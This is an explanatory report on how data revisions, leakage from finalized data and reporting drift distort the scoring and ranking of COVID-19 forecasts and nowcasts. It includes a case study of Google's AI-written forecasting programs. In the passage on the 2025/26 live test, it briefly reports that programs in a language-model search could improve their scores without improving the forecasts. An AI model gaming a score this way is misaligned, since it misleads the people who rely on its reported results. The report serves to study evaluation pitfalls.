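| End of the two-week horizon, as published October 12 | 236 | 8.7 | 130.7 |
| Four weeks after the target date, October 31 | 404 | 167.3 | 21.3 |
| Latest download | 404 | 167.3 | 21.3 |

If the count is 404, model A's interval misses it by 154. Its interval score is 40 + 4 × 154 = 656, and its WIS is (½ × 174 + ¼ × 656) / 1.5 = 167.3. Model B's interval contains the count, so its WIS is (½ × 24 + ¼ × 80) / 1.5 = 21.3. Model A scores far better against the first two versions of the count and far worse against the other two, although neither forecast changed.

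A revision changes which of two point forecasts has the smaller absolute error when it moves the count past the midpoint between them. Here the midpoint is 305, and the count moves from 236 to 404. If both forecasts had been below 223, every revision in the table would have increased both errors by the same amount, so their order would not have changed.

A smaller revision can also reverse the ranking of two forecasts. Suppose the first death count is 190 and the settled one is 200, a backfill error of 5%, which is about the average that Kamarthi and colleagues found for deaths. Against the first count, a forecast of 192 beats a forecast of 199, with an error of 2 rather than 9. Against the settled count, the forecast of 199 is better, with an error of 1 rather than 8.

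Evaluations average scores over many weeks and places, so ranking changes in opposite directions can cancel out. They cancel only partly when most revisions go the same way. Late reports tend to raise counts, so scoring against later versions of the data tends to favor models that forecast higher counts.

### A change of rank in Germany

In the German hospitalization study, eight models produced nowcasts, which estimate what an incomplete recent figure will become once late reports are in. Every day from November 22, 2021, to April 29, 2022, each model estimated the settled figures for that day and the 28 days before it. Wolffram and colleagues also combined the estimates into an ensemble. Before collecting most of the nowcasts, they announced that they would score them against the data as they stood on August 8, 2022, about 100 days after the study ended.

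For days up to a week back, the ensemble that averaged the models had the best WIS, and ILM, a model from the Technical University of Ilmenau, was a close second. When the team repeated the scoring with later versions of the data, ILM scored better than the ensemble.

Most of the models ignored hospitalizations reported more than about 40 days late, so their estimates were too low, and their scores got worse with each new batch of late reports. ILM allowed for delays of up to 84 days and tended to estimate too high. As the official figures rose toward its estimates, its score at first improved and then leveled off. When the team later reran ILM with a limit of 42 days, it also tended to estimate too low.

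However, the later ranking is not necessarily more accurate, because late additions to the hospitalization counts make overestimates look smaller. ILM predicted hospitalizations from confirmed cases and assumed that the same share of cases would need hospital care. Omicron caused less severe illness than Delta, so the model's estimates were too high in January 2022.

The other models' scores mostly worsened in parallel, so changing the version had little effect on their ranking. Nowcasts are also an extreme case because they predict the revisions themselves. For a forecast of next month's deaths, uncertainty about the epidemic usually matters much more than revisions do.

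*On the assessment of the ability of measurements, nowcasts, and forecasts* later evaluated the same nowcasts, taking the data of February 8, 2024, as the true values. That version is exactly 18 months newer than the one Wolffram and colleagues chose, so the errors in the two papers can't be compared directly, even for the same model on the same day.

### Did revisions change the conclusions about US case forecasts?

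Lopez and colleagues checked whether revisions had affected their evaluation of 9.7 million forecasts of COVID-19 cases, made from July 2020 to December 2021. They compared the counts first reported for each state and the District of Columbia with those in the file of April 2, 2022. Of 4,241 weekly counts, 721 (17%) included at least one day that the source later revised. The revisions affected 43 of the 51 jurisdictions.

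They then removed those weeks and repeated the regression analysis that related each team's scores to the phase of the epidemic. The results were essentially unchanged. A second check removed weeks with outliers, such as days when a state had uploaded a backlog, along with the week after each. This also gave similar results. (The paper reports outliers in 686 of 27,489 "weeks", but 27,489 is 51 jurisdictions times 539 days, so these are probably days.)

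This is good evidence that revisions did not cause the study's main finding, which was that case forecasts failed when cases were rising or falling quickly. During the growth phases of three large waves, fewer than half of the 95% prediction intervals contained the reported count. Revisions to a sixth of the weeks could hardly explain so many misses.

The check is less informative about rankings. Lopez and colleagues left out the revised weeks and did not score them again with the first published counts. A model might rank higher in those weeks under one version of the counts than under another, and the analysis would not detect it. The result also does not carry over to other data. The Johns Hopkins series dates cases by when they were reported, which keeps many late-reported cases from changing the counts for earlier weeks. An evaluation based on insurance claims or German hospitalizations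 would have found revisions in nearly every week.

### The case for each version

The first published value is available at once, never changes, and is often the number on which officials act. A German state that wanted to know whether it would cross a threshold needed a forecast of this frozen value, however incomplete it was. But the first published value is a poor choice for comparing models of the epidemic, because it depends on reporting speed as well as the number of patients, and reporting was much faster in Bremen than in Saxony.

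An evaluator who uses the counts reported at the end of the forecast horizon can score a forecast as soon as it expires, with the figures its users can see at the time. This suits a team monitoring its own model. The drawback is that health departments have had less time to correct the later counts. In a 28-day forecast, they have had nearly four weeks to correct the first day's count and no time to correct the last day's.

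The latest download is usually closest to what happened, which matters most to historians and researchers studying transmission. But each study downloads a different version. Counts for earlier dates have also had longer to be revised than counts for later ones. In the German study, the first day's figure had more than eight months of revisions and the last day's had about three. The latest download may also include changes of definition that no forecaster could have foreseen, which a later section discusses.

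Scoring forecasts against the counts available after a fixed delay treats every week alike, and an evaluator can announce the delay before the first forecast arrives. But no single delay suits all data. Two weeks were enough for cases in Massachusetts, while many insurance claims needed two months or more. Revisions after the cutoff don't affect the score, even if they correct an obvious mistake.

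The fixed delay seems the best of the four for ranking models, provided the evaluator first checks how quickly the source's counts settle. The European hub's four weeks look reasonable for deaths, given the average of about three weeks in the US data. Four weeks would have been too short for German hospitalizations, which were only about 85% complete after two weeks and still rising after ten.

Evaluators should tell forecasters in advance which version they will use for scoring, because it determines what forecasters should predict. If the first published figure misses half of all hospitalizations, a forecaster who expects 1,000 hospitalizations should forecast about 500 if scored against that figure and 1,000 if scored against the settled one. The WIS encourages honest forecasts only of the version used for scoring.

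Evaluators can also save the file they used and score the forecasts again with another version, as Wolffram and colleagues did. If the order of two models changes, the difference between them was too small, or too dependent on reporting delays, to support a ranking. Recent weeks may not have reached the chosen delay when the study ends. Ahmed recommends leaving those outcomes blank, because filling them from the latest download would mix two versions in one average.

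## How much does revised input data overstate a model's accuracy?

The previous section scored the same forecasts against different counts. This section keeps the outcome fixed and looks at information leakage, where a model's input includes corrections made after the forecast date.

Suppose a health department reports 80 hospital admissions for the latest week and later revises the figure to 100. The next week's count is 105. A persistence forecast, which repeats the latest count, is 80 on the forecast date, an error of 25. If a researcher downloads the data a year later and applies the same rule to the same date, the forecast is 100 and the error is 5. Using the revised data makes the error 80% smaller.

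The distortion from revised data matters most when only one of the forecasts being compared uses that data. Suppose a team forecasting live allowed for late reports and predicted 90, which was off by 15. That error is smaller than the error of a persistence forecast made at the time, but three times that of a persistence forecast run later on finalized data.

Leakage can also lead a researcher to choose the wrong model. The table also includes a rule that raises the latest count by a quarter to make up for late reports.

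| Rule | Error with the vintage (80) | Error with finalized data (100) |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat the latest count | 25 | 5 |
| Raise the latest count by a quarter | 5 | 20 |

Anyone who tests the two rules on finalized data will prefer persistence, although the other rule would have worked better on the day.

Leakage does not improve every forecast. If the next week's count had been 85, persistence would have missed by 5 with the vintage and by 15 with finalized data. Leakage helps on average because the finalized counts of neighboring weeks tend to be close, while an incomplete count is often far from both. Ahmed proposes running a model on both versions as a routine check, and found in simulated data that the later values did not improve every error measure. Because the check replaces only figures that already existed in some form on the forecast date, it would miss other leaks, such as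 scaling the data by an average that includes future weeks.

### The same models on both versions of the data

The cleanest way to measure leakage is to run the same models twice, as in the example. *Can auxiliary indicators improve COVID-19 forecasting and hotspot prediction?* (McDonald, Bien and colleagues, 2021) did this for COVID-19 case rates in 306 US hospital referral regions, areas defined by where people go for major hospital care. Their simplest model predicted a region's case rate 7 to 21 days ahead from its current rate and its rates one and two weeks earlier. Five other models each added one indicator, taken from insurance claims, web searches or an online survey.

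In their main analysis, McDonald and colleagues used vintages, the data as they stood when each forecast would have been made. For the supplement, they retrained all the models on finalized data. At seven days ahead, every model's weighted interval score (WIS), an error measure, was at least 8% higher with vintages than with finalized data. The gap shrank at longer horizons, where forecasts depend less on the most recent counts.

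Finalized data raised the measured accuracy of some models more than others. Two of the indicators measured the share of outpatient visits for COVID-related symptoms, using claims from different providers. The models using these indicators performed very similarly with finalized data but differed substantially with the data available at the time of each forecast. McDonald and colleagues attribute this to differences in how the two sources fill in late claims. A study that used only finalized data would have suggested that forecasters could use either provider.

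The size of the distortion also depended on the task. One of these claims indicators was the least affected when the team forecast case rates, but among the most affected when the team predicted which regions would become hotspots. Researchers therefore cannot measure the distortion once for a data source and subtract it from every result.

Even the model without indicators did better with finalized data, because case rates are also revised. The team used finalized web-search data in both analyses, so the difference between the web-search model's two scores came entirely from revisions to case rates. Any advantage from later revisions to the search data remained in the main results.

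An 8% distortion is large compared with the effects measured in such studies. In most regions, adding an indicator improved the forecasts by only 2.5% to 10%. A researcher who tested one model on finalized data and another on the versions available at forecast time could easily find a difference of that size between two equally good models.

### How an AI-written model beat the CDC ensemble

The best-known recent claim in COVID-19 forecasting came from a comparison of this kind, in *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software* (Aygün, Belyaeva and colleagues, 2025; published in *Nature* in 2026). The paper presents Empirical Research Assistance (ERA), a system built at Google that writes and improves scientific programs.

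ERA needs a task with a numerical score. A large language model writes a program for the task, and the system runs and scores it. The system then selects one of the programs written so far, favoring those that scored well and those it has rarely selected. The language model rewrites that program, and the cycle repeats. Each COVID-19 run produced 2,000 programs and used the WIS as the score.

The programs forecast weekly COVID-19 admissions in 52 states and territories for the current week and the next three, the same task the US hub had set its teams for the 2024/25 season. They could use past admissions and population figures. For each part of the season, ERA selected a program by its performance over the preceding six weeks and used it to forecast the next weeks. The resulting model, Google Retrospective, had a mean WIS of 25.9, 11% lower than the 29.1 of the CDC's ensemble. It also scored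 better than the ensemble in most states.

But ERA and the hub's teams had different data. The hub's teams submitted forecasts every week, using whatever hospitals had reported by then. Aygün and colleagues used the data available on May 1, 2025, for the entire season, "thus ignoring potential differences in data available at the date of forecast", as they wrote in their methods section. They had described the task as prediction from "lagged and noisy real-time data", which only the hub's teams had. The abstract reports ERA's win without mentioning this difference.

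The abstract's claim that ERA generated 14 models that outperformed the ensemble comes from a much shorter test, with forecasts for only three reference dates (April 5, 12 and 19, 2025). Ten of the 14 models were hybrids, in which the language model combined ideas from two existing hub models.

| Mean WIS | Google Retrospective | CDC ensemble | Best hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024/25 season | 25.9 | 29.1 | – |
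| Three dates in April 2025 | 14.39 | 12.85 | 11.63 |

The model that won over the season lost to the ensemble in April. It used May 1 data, which were months newer than the live teams' data at the start of the season but only two to four weeks newer by April. Its loss after this advantage shrank fits the leakage explanation, but the best hybrid used the same data and still won. Three dates are too few to settle the question. The hybrid had ranked second in the six weeks before the test, though, so someone might have picked it in advance.

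Program selection could also have leaked information from the test period. For the hybrids, the six weeks used for selection ended on March 29. A three-week-ahead forecast from that date covers the week ending April 19, which falls in the test period. If the search scored all four horizons on the last selection dates, it chose programs partly by how well they fit weeks in the test period.

Aygün and colleagues plot the forecasts for five places and argue that the improvement reflects better accuracy "rather than statistical artifacts". The plots cannot rule out leakage, because a model with corrected inputs would also follow the outcomes closely.

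*Single-cell analysis and infectious disease forecasting*, a September 2025 post about the preprint, raised the problem early. Its author had been on a team that submitted forecasts to the US hub during the pandemic. The author called the result "not trivial" but warned that models with strong retrospective results had failed in real time, when reports were incomplete and later corrected. The author wanted to see a live test before calling the result a breakthrough.

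### Did leakage cause the gain?

In August 2026, Bracher and Funk published a re-analysis that grouped the forecasts by how much the counts were revised after the forecast date. If leakage had produced the model's gain, the model should have beaten the ensemble where counts changed a lot and only matched it where they barely changed.

Where revisions were at most 1%, the model and the ensemble were about equally accurate. Where revisions exceeded 25%, the model's WIS was 31% lower than the ensemble's (relative WIS 0.69). Nine of the 1,430 cases accounted for 20% of the total gain, compared with about 0.6% if the gain had been spread evenly. Bracher and Funk conclude that information leakage caused the gain.

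Because the WIS is measured in admissions, a few large misses in large states can have this much influence. If the model had matched the ensemble exactly wherever revisions were 25% or less, the remaining forecasts would have needed to account for about 35% of the ensemble's total WIS to produce an 11% gain overall. A much smaller share of the forecasts could account for that much of the WIS.

The grouping alone does not prove causation, because large revisions do not occur at random. They may be more common in places with few hospitals, or during a surge, when reporting systems are strained. If ERA's model was better at forecasting volatile epidemics, its advantage would have grown with the size of the revisions even without leakage.

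It is harder to argue that the model was better at handling incomplete data. ERA selected its programs using data that had already been corrected, so programs that allow for late reports had no advantage in the search. As in the example with two rules, the search may even have favored programs that rely too heavily on the latest count.

Two further comparisons would help separate leakage from real skill in volatile periods. The first groups the forecasts of other live models in the same way. If several of them also beat the ensemble by a wide margin where revisions were large, volatility would be a plausible explanation, since those models had no access to later data. The second compares forecast horizons. McDonald and colleagues found that leakage matters most for the shortest forecasts, so any gain from leakage should be concentrated in the current week and the week after.

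The most direct test is to run ERA's best programs, which Google has published, on the data vintages available at the time of each forecast. This would show how much of the gain remains without later revisions. Finding out what ERA could have achieved with those vintages from the start would require repeating the whole search on them, since it might then find programs that correct for late reports.

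Even without these tests, leakage is the best explanation for most of the gain. The strongest evidence is that the model's advantage disappeared in the group with revisions of at most 1%, where the model and the ensemble had nearly the same information. This also suggests that any leak through the selection of programs had little effect, because it would have helped the model in that group too. Leakage could also explain the size of the gain. The ensemble's WIS was about 12% higher than the model's, and the models of McDonald and colleagues scored at least 8% worse on vintages than on finalized data. The two figures are only roughly comparable, because McDonald and colleagues used daily case rates.

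With vintages throughout, the model might have kept a small lead or fallen behind. Where revisions were small, it did as well as a combination of models by expert teams, which is a good result for a program that used only past admissions and population figures.

The same question arises whenever a paper compares a retrospective model with a live ensemble. *Generative diffusion models for spatiotemporal influenza forecasting* (2026) tests a model called Influpaint on two influenza seasons, with scores based on "finalized ground-truth data". Influpaint's total WIS was 6% lower than that of the CDC's influenza ensemble in 2023/24 and 19% lower in 2024/25. Scoring both against the same finalized counts is fair. But the comparison is fair overall only if Influpaint's inputs were the versions of the data that the live teams had, and the use of finalized data for scoring does not establish this.

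### The live test in 2025/26

Google's researchers also submitted forecasts to the live hubs. *Prospective multi-pathogen disease forecasting using autonomous LLM-guided tree search* (Martinson, Brenner and colleagues, 2026) reports their forecasts from the 2025/26 US respiratory season. They used a related system that also has a language model write and improve programs, and they combined several of these programs into an ensemble. Because they submitted their forecasts before the outcomes existed, they had the same incomplete counts as every other team.

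Across influenza, COVID-19 and respiratory syncytial virus (RSV), the machine-written ensemble "consistently matched or outperformed" the CDC's hub ensembles. According to Bracher and Funk, it finished first on the leaderboards for all three diseases:

- **Influenza:** CDC's *Flu Hospital Admissions as of February 11, 2026* (2026) lists the Google team's model among that week's contributors, which confirms that it forecast live.
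- **COVID-19:** A Google ensemble is among the forecasters in Delphi's *Recent scores* (2026), so a group outside Google was also scoring its forecasts during the season.
- **RSV:** The system had little past data to learn from, which makes its performance here more notable than another win on a long series would have been.

Nicholas Reich of the University of Massachusetts Amherst, whose laboratory helped launch the US hub, co-wrote the paper. He had also commented on the manuscript by Aygün and colleagues.

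These results do not contradict the re-analysis. Bracher and Funk's finding concerns the 11% gain in 2024/25, when the model had later data than its competitors, and does not imply that AI-written models forecast badly. The live results cannot show that the earlier gain was real, because they come from a different season and a different system. For example, Martinson and colleagues measured errors on a logarithmic scale during the search, after finding that this kept programs from improving their scores without improving the forecasts. They also used an automated judge to check that each program followed the scientific theory it was supposed to implement.

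The live paper appeared in May 2026, three months before the re-analysis, so it was not written as a reply. Still, its results from the 2025/26 season are better evidence that AI can write competitive COVID-19 forecasting models than the 11% figure, which readers can disregard on this question.

### When finalized data are a deliberate choice

Some researchers deliberately use finalized data to learn whether a signal could help under ideal conditions. In *Assessing the utility of COVID-19 case reports as a leading indicator*, Reich, Wang and colleagues (2023) asked whether reported cases help to predict hospital admissions in California and Massachusetts. Cases seem like an obvious predictor, since people usually test positive before they are admitted.

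The team built models with three kinds of input: past admissions alone, admissions plus cases by the date of report, and admissions plus cases by a date closer to infection, such as the date of the test. It tried 224 versions in California and 168 in Massachusetts on forecasts from December 2020 to June 2021. It then tested the best version for each kind of input over a period that ran until May 2022. All models used the data as they stood on July 26, 2022. They also used counts up to the Monday of each forecast, which gave them one to three more days of data than a live forecaster would have had.

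Adding case data did not consistently improve forecasts. Models with report-date cases were about as accurate as those without cases. Models with test-date cases did better in many weeks but were the least accurate overall, because of a few very large errors near the peak of the Omicron wave. On January 3, 2022, the Massachusetts model with test-date cases predicted 1,559 hospital admissions for January 31. The model without cases predicted 441, and the actual number was 198.

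Reich and colleagues argue that if case data do not help even when the final figures are available immediately, they would help even less in real time. The negative result is therefore more informative than a positive one would have been, because a positive result might have depended on corrections that arrived too late to use in real time.

The argument is strongest for cases counted by test date. When a forecast is due, the counts for the last three days in Massachusetts and the last seven in California tend to be too low, so a live model would have had a weaker signal. On July 12, 2021, near the start of the Delta wave, the study's California model with test-date cases predicted 699 admissions for August 9. The model without cases predicted 458, and the actual number was 976. The test-date counts available on July 12 showed a smaller rise than the final ones, so a live forecast using them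 would probably have had a smaller advantage over the model without cases.

The argument is weaker for report-date cases. Early admissions counts are revised too, so a model that uses only admissions would also do worse in real time. If report-date cases were more complete than admissions on a given Monday, they could be more useful in real time than with finalized data. The study shows that cases add little to *final* admissions counts, but only a test with data vintages can show whether they could compensate for incomplete ones.

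Hindsight also influenced this study's choice of method. After seeing the first test results, the team found that case reports had begun to show zeros on weekends and holidays, which its models could not handle. It changed the method, repeated the selection and ran the test again. Reich and colleagues disclose this as a limitation but argue that a forecaster at the time might have made the same change. Replacing the finalized data with the versions available at the time would not have removed this problem, because the researchers would still have changed the method after seeing test results.

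Researchers can therefore use finalized data to test whether a signal has potential, or how different methods perform without reporting delays. They cannot use it to show that a model would have beaten teams that forecast live. The two claims indicators showed that they also cannot use it to rank inputs that are revised by different amounts.

### When a model has been trained on later data

Vintages solve the problem only if the model was trained without data published after the forecast date. This is easy to ensure for a small statistical model, which a researcher can fit from scratch for each date. It is much harder for a foundation model, which its developer trained beforehand on a large collection of data. Ahmed points out that giving such a model only the data available on the forecast date cannot erase what it learned from later observations or revisions.

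Admissions in Massachusetts stood at 339 on January 3, 2022, peaked at 495 on January 13 and fell to 198 by the end of the month. All three of Reich and colleagues' models missed the fall in their January 3 forecasts. A foundation model given exactly the data available on January 3 may now predict both the peak and the fall if its training data include the Omicron wave, because it has already learned that pattern. Checking its inputs for revisions would find no problem, but its low error would be little evidence of how well it would forecast a new wave.

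Information about the Massachusetts wave can leak into a model even if the training data doesn't include the Massachusetts series. Admissions in neighboring states peaked at similar times, and a model trained on text may have learned from articles about the wave. So even when a developer publishes the training data, it is difficult to rule out a leak by searching for the test series.

Test data leakage has already affected general forecasting benchmarks. GIFT-Eval, which contains 28 datasets from several fields, compares models on tasks that include "zero-shot" forecasting, in which a model predicts series it was not trained on. Aygün and colleagues report that its organizers redefined this category in August 2025 because many foundation models had been trained on test data.

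In ERA, the language model writes the forecasting program rather than the forecasts, so any leak is less direct. It could still affect which methods the model tries or which seasonal patterns it builds into the code. Aygün and colleagues compared language models on an influenza forecasting task, where programs written with Gemini 2.5 Flash reached a WIS of 93.07 and those written with the newer Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 72.70. The newer model may be better at programming. But if its training text extends past the season used in the test, it may also have learned how that season went. The scores alone are not enough to distinguish these explanations.

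A researcher can avoid this leak by testing a model only on weeks that come after its training data, or by submitting its forecasts live. For most foundation models released since 2023, the first option excludes every major COVID-19 wave of 2020 to 2022, the periods forecasters would most like to test on.

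## What happened when reporting practices and data sources changed?

Reporting drift is a change over time in what a reported count measures, caused by changes in testing, definitions, reporting rules or data sources rather than by the epidemic. Because of it, 1,000 reported cases in January may not mean the same thing as 1,000 in June. A data vintage shows which figures a forecaster had on a given day, but not whether their meaning had changed. Reporting drift can therefore distort a comparison even if every forecast was made in real time and no count was ever revised.

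Suppose a state reports 10,000 cases one week and 7,000 the next. The fall could have several causes:

- **Real change:** 30% fewer people caught the virus.
- **Reporting drift:** Just as many people caught it, but the state closed some testing sites and found fewer of them.
- **Incomplete data:** Some laboratories were late, and a revision will later raise the 7,000 to 10,000.

Only the last of these can be detected in an archive of past versions of the data. After reporting drift, the figure of 7,000 is final and correct because the state did confirm 7,000 cases, so waiting longer before scoring doesn't help. To tell drift from a real change, an analyst needs other evidence, such as the share of tests that are positive or the number of deaths above the normal level for the time of year.

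A model that forecasts reported cases has to predict both the number of infections and the share of them that gets reported. If I is the number of infections and p is the reported share, the count is p × I. When infections grow by 10% in a week and the reported share falls by 10%, the count falls by 1% (1.1 × 0.9 = 0.99). A model could predict the infections perfectly and still forecast a rise in the count if it assumed that the reported share stayed constant.

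### Why counts drift

Rules on who can get a test directly affect case counts. In early September 2020, Poland began to require four simultaneous symptoms for a test, and in late October it lowered the requirement to one. Bracher and colleagues note that these changes limit comparisons over time. They also note that a very high share of Polish tests were positive, which suggests that many infections went uncounted. Home tests later had a similar effect in many countries, because positive results that people didn't report were not counted.

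Testing rules often change while the epidemic itself is changing. Germany changed its testing rules in November 2020, around the start of a partial lockdown, and case growth slowed more than almost any model had predicted. On November 18, Germany's public health institute warned that the figures for November 9 to 15 were only partly comparable with those of earlier weeks. Some of the models' error that month may have come from the change in testing rules, but the case counts alone cannot show how much.

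Death counts also depend on the definition of a COVID-19 death. The definition may require a positive test, or it may include probable deaths, which doctors attribute to the disease without one. Adding probable deaths raises the count even if no more people are dying.

Drift can also occur when a source changes how it dates events. For example, a switch from the date of death to the date of report moves deaths from one week to another. The German and Polish hub used report dates because they give stable figures and because the date of first symptoms was available for only 50–70% of German cases and was not public for Poland.

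The hub assigned cases to the date they were reported, so backlogs could distort its weekly counts. On November 24, 2020, Poland added 22,000 cases from previous weeks to its record. The hub's main ensemble had an average error of about 14,200 cases for Poland at one week ahead, so a batch this large could make up most of a forecast's error that week. Only two teams, both Polish, explicitly allowed for the extra cases. Following local news helps in live forecasting, but the accuracy gained that way is little evidence of how well a model describes the spread of infection.

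### Five counts of deaths in New York

Sources can disagree even about the same day in the same state. Chin, Samia and colleagues (2020), in *A Case Study in Model Failure?*, examined forecasts of daily deaths in New York State from March 25 to June 5, 2020. The four models they evaluated had learned from different data:

| Model | First forecast | Source of death counts |
|---|---|---|
| IHME | March 25 | *New York Times* |
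| Youyang Gu, an independent modeler | April 2 | Johns Hopkins daily reports |
| University of Texas at Austin | April 14 | *New York Times* until May 5, then Johns Hopkins time series |
| Los Alamos National Laboratory | April 16 | Johns Hopkins daily reports |

The Johns Hopkins University time series is a corrected version of the university's daily reports, so the two differed. Daily counts from the COVID Tracking Project and USAFacts differed from both.

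Some of the differences came from how the sources defined COVID-19 deaths. The *New York Times* counted only confirmed deaths until May 7, when it added probable ones, while both Johns Hopkins files included probable deaths. Chin and colleagues calculated daily deaths by subtracting each day's running total from the next, so the change in definition produced a spike in the *Times* series in early May. The corrected Johns Hopkins series has a negative number of deaths on April 19 because of a correction to earlier errors.

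Only 10.2% of the predictions fell within 10% of the reported count. Disagreement between sources cannot explain this, because each model was compared with the source it was trained on. Random variation explains only part of it. If the expected number of deaths in New York on a given day were 100, chance alone would put the actual number outside the range from 90 to 110 about 30% of the time. Irregular reporting would add to that, but hardly enough to make nine out of ten predictions miss.

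Chin and colleagues also scored every model against three of the sources, and no model was consistently the most accurate against any of them. A model got more than 30% of its predictions within 10% of the count in only two cases, IHME scored against the Johns Hopkins daily reports and Los Alamos scored against the *New York Times*. Each model did best against a source it had not been trained on, which suggests that luck and noise in the data played a large part.

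The study is weaker evidence about which model was best. It has no baseline, so it doesn't show whether the models beat a forecast of no change. The models also started on different dates. The Los Alamos model's 95% intervals came closest to containing 95% of the outcomes, but its forecasts didn't cover the first three weeks, and errors tended to shrink over time.

The IHME results show how a change in a data source can be confused with a change in a model. On May 4, the institute revised its model and made its intervals much narrower. From then on, 47.4% of daily death counts fell outside the 95% intervals. But on May 7 the *New York Times*, IHME's source, changed its definition of a COVID-19 death. Some of the misses may be due to the new definition, and the percentage does not separate those from misses due to the revised model.

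### Johns Hopkins or the ECDC?

The choice of source mattered less in Germany and Poland. Seven of the 14 models there used data from the European Centre for Disease Prevention and Control (ECDC), and the other seven used data from Johns Hopkins. Bracher and colleagues had named in advance the ECDC as their main source. They repeated the whole evaluation with Johns Hopkins data and reported that the overall results "seem robust to this choice".

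For running totals, they first had to align the two sources. For example, if Johns Hopkins had counted 10,000 more cases than the ECDC by the last day before a forecast, they subtracted 10,000 from any forecast based on Johns Hopkins data before scoring it against ECDC data. This removes the gap on that day, but not later changes in it.

Germany and Poland may have been easier than New York because their forecasts covered weekly totals. If one source dates a death to Tuesday and another to Wednesday, two daily counts change but the weekly total usually doesn't. The finding concerns the overall results, so two closely matched models could still change order.

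The ECDC stopped publishing daily data on December 14, 2020, five days before the study ended. For the last week, the team used figures from the German public health institute and the Polish health ministry. These had matched the ECDC's figures until then, so the switch probably did little harm. The team could compare the sources only because it had already been collecting the national figures for another purpose.

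The European hub, which covered 32 countries, used Johns Hopkins data so that all countries' figures came from one database. But Sherratt, Gruson and colleagues (2023) explain in *Predictive performance of multi-model ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 across European nations* that the database mixed national figures with sums of regional ones. This made it difficult to trace delays and inconsistencies to their origin, or to tell how much they biased each country's scores. Even within this one database, counts may have meant different things in different countries.

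Forecasters and evaluators can also use different sources without intending to. White, McCorvie and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing the accuracy of California county level COVID-19 hospitalization forecasts*, scored forecasts of the number of patients in the hospital against state data. They note that many teams may have fitted their models to federal data instead. If the two sources differed for a county, a model trained on federal data would have started with an error unrelated to its method.

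### When US sources stopped

The US COVID-19 Forecast Hub named Johns Hopkins as its "ground truth" for cases and deaths from the start, which avoided such a mismatch until that source closed. The table lists the main US changes. The dates for the original hub come from the COVID-19 Forecast Hub's website. Those for hospital reporting come from *Updates to the Condition of Participation (CoP) Requirements for Hospitals* (2024) by the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs the largest US public health insurance programs and can exclude hospitals from them.

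| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| September 2, 2020 | Federal COVID-19 reporting requirements for hospitals take effect |
| February 20, 2023 | The original hub ends its case forecasts |
| March 6, 2023 | The hub ends its combined death forecasts |
| March 10, 2023 | Johns Hopkins stops updating its counts |
| April 30, 2024 | The hospital reporting requirements expire |
| May 1, 2024 | The hub stops accepting forecasts |
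| November 1, 2024 | Hospitals must report again, now under a new rule |
| June 2025 | The CDC's new hub accepts forecasts of emergency department visits |

The CDC stopped publishing case forecasts well before the hub stopped collecting them. CDC's *COVID-19 Forecasting and Mathematical Modeling* gives February 2022 as the date the CDC stopped, although other accounts give December 2021. A study that takes its forecasts from the CDC's site may therefore end a year earlier than one that uses the hub's archive.

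Some models also stopped when data collection ended. A Columbia University laboratory had published case projections for US counties, and its last set, for March 6 to April 15, 2023, projected rising cases. Columbia University's *Shutting down our COVID-19 data visualization and mapping tools* (2023) explains that the team stopped because no one was systematically collecting the data it needed, "not because we think the pandemic is over". Anyone testing a case model on later waves has to add data from a different source, and a jump where the two series meet may come from the change of source.

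The CDC's hospital series omits data from April 28 to November 1, 2024, because reporting was not mandatory then. CDC's *Weekly United States COVID-19 Hospitalization Metrics by County* (2026) has no updates after May 3, 2024. A model for the 2024/25 season, such as Google's in the previous section, therefore lacked a complete official hospital record for the preceding summer.

The forecasts before and after the gap also have different targets. The original hub collected forecasts of daily admissions up to 28 days ahead, while the CDC's hub collects forecasts of weekly totals for the current week and the next three. So a team's average error in 2022 is not comparable with its average error in 2025, even if the team never changed its model.

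The new rule does not guarantee complete data, as low reporting rates in October 2026 show. CMS checks compliance every 28 days and sends a hospital a warning letter after each incomplete period, up to a maximum of four. The hospital has another 30 days after the fourth letter, so it could go more than four months without complete reports before risking exclusion from the insurance programs. If the share of hospitals reporting rises or falls during that time, admissions appear to rise or fall with it.

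Questions on the reporting forms can also change. In *Agency Forms Undergoing Paperwork Reduction Act Review* (2025), CDC asked for permission to slightly reword its hospital and nursing home questions. Such edits may not affect the number of reported admissions, but an evaluator who pools several seasons has to check whether they do.

The newest target, the percentage of emergency department visits due to COVID-19, avoids some of these problems. Reporting is voluntary, but many hospitals send the data automatically, and the CDC describes the resulting visit levels as reasonably stable. However, the percentage also depends on how many people visit for other reasons, so a severe influenza season could lower it even if COVID-19 visits did not fall.

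### The same mistake, a smaller error

When reporting practices change, the size of a model's error changes even if the model is equally good. Suppose 100,000 people catch the virus in a week and a model's forecast is 20% too high.

| Share of infections reported | Reported cases | Forecast | Absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|
| One third | 33,333 | 40,000 | 6,667 |
| One tenth | 10,000 | 12,000 | 2,000 |

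The error falls by 70% because testing became less complete. A study of a later wave, when few people went to testing sites, could report a much lower average error than a study of an earlier wave, even if forecasting had not improved.

Drift can distort a comparison even when two models forecast the same weeks and face the same drift, because it changes how much each wave counts in the average. Suppose two waves each have 100,000 infections in the week forecast. Model A is 10% too high in the first wave and 30% too high in the second. Model B is 20% too high in the first and 15% too high in the second.

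| Measure | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute error, one third reported in both waves | 6,667 | 5,833 |
| Mean absolute error, one third reported in the first wave and one tenth in the second | 3,167 | 4,083 |
| Mean error on the logarithmic scale, in either situation | 0.18 | 0.16 |

Model B has the lower error when reporting is constant, but model A has the lower error if reporting drops in the second wave, because its large mistake then involves fewer reported cases. The ranking on the logarithmic scale is the same in both cases.

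### Scoring on the logarithmic scale

Bosse, Abbott and colleagues (2023), in *Scoring epidemiological forecasts on transformed scales*, propose taking the natural logarithm of both the forecast and the outcome before calculating the score. For a forecast ŷ and an outcome y, the absolute error becomes

|log ŷ − log y| = |log(ŷ / y)|.

The error on the log scale depends only on the ratio of the forecast to the outcome, so if both contain the same reported share p, it cancels out. A forecast that is 20% too high has an error of log 1.2, or about 0.18, whether the count is 33,333 or 10,000. For small errors, the log error is close to the percentage error. The WIS can also be calculated on the log scale by taking the logarithm of every quantile and of the outcome, then applying the usual formula.

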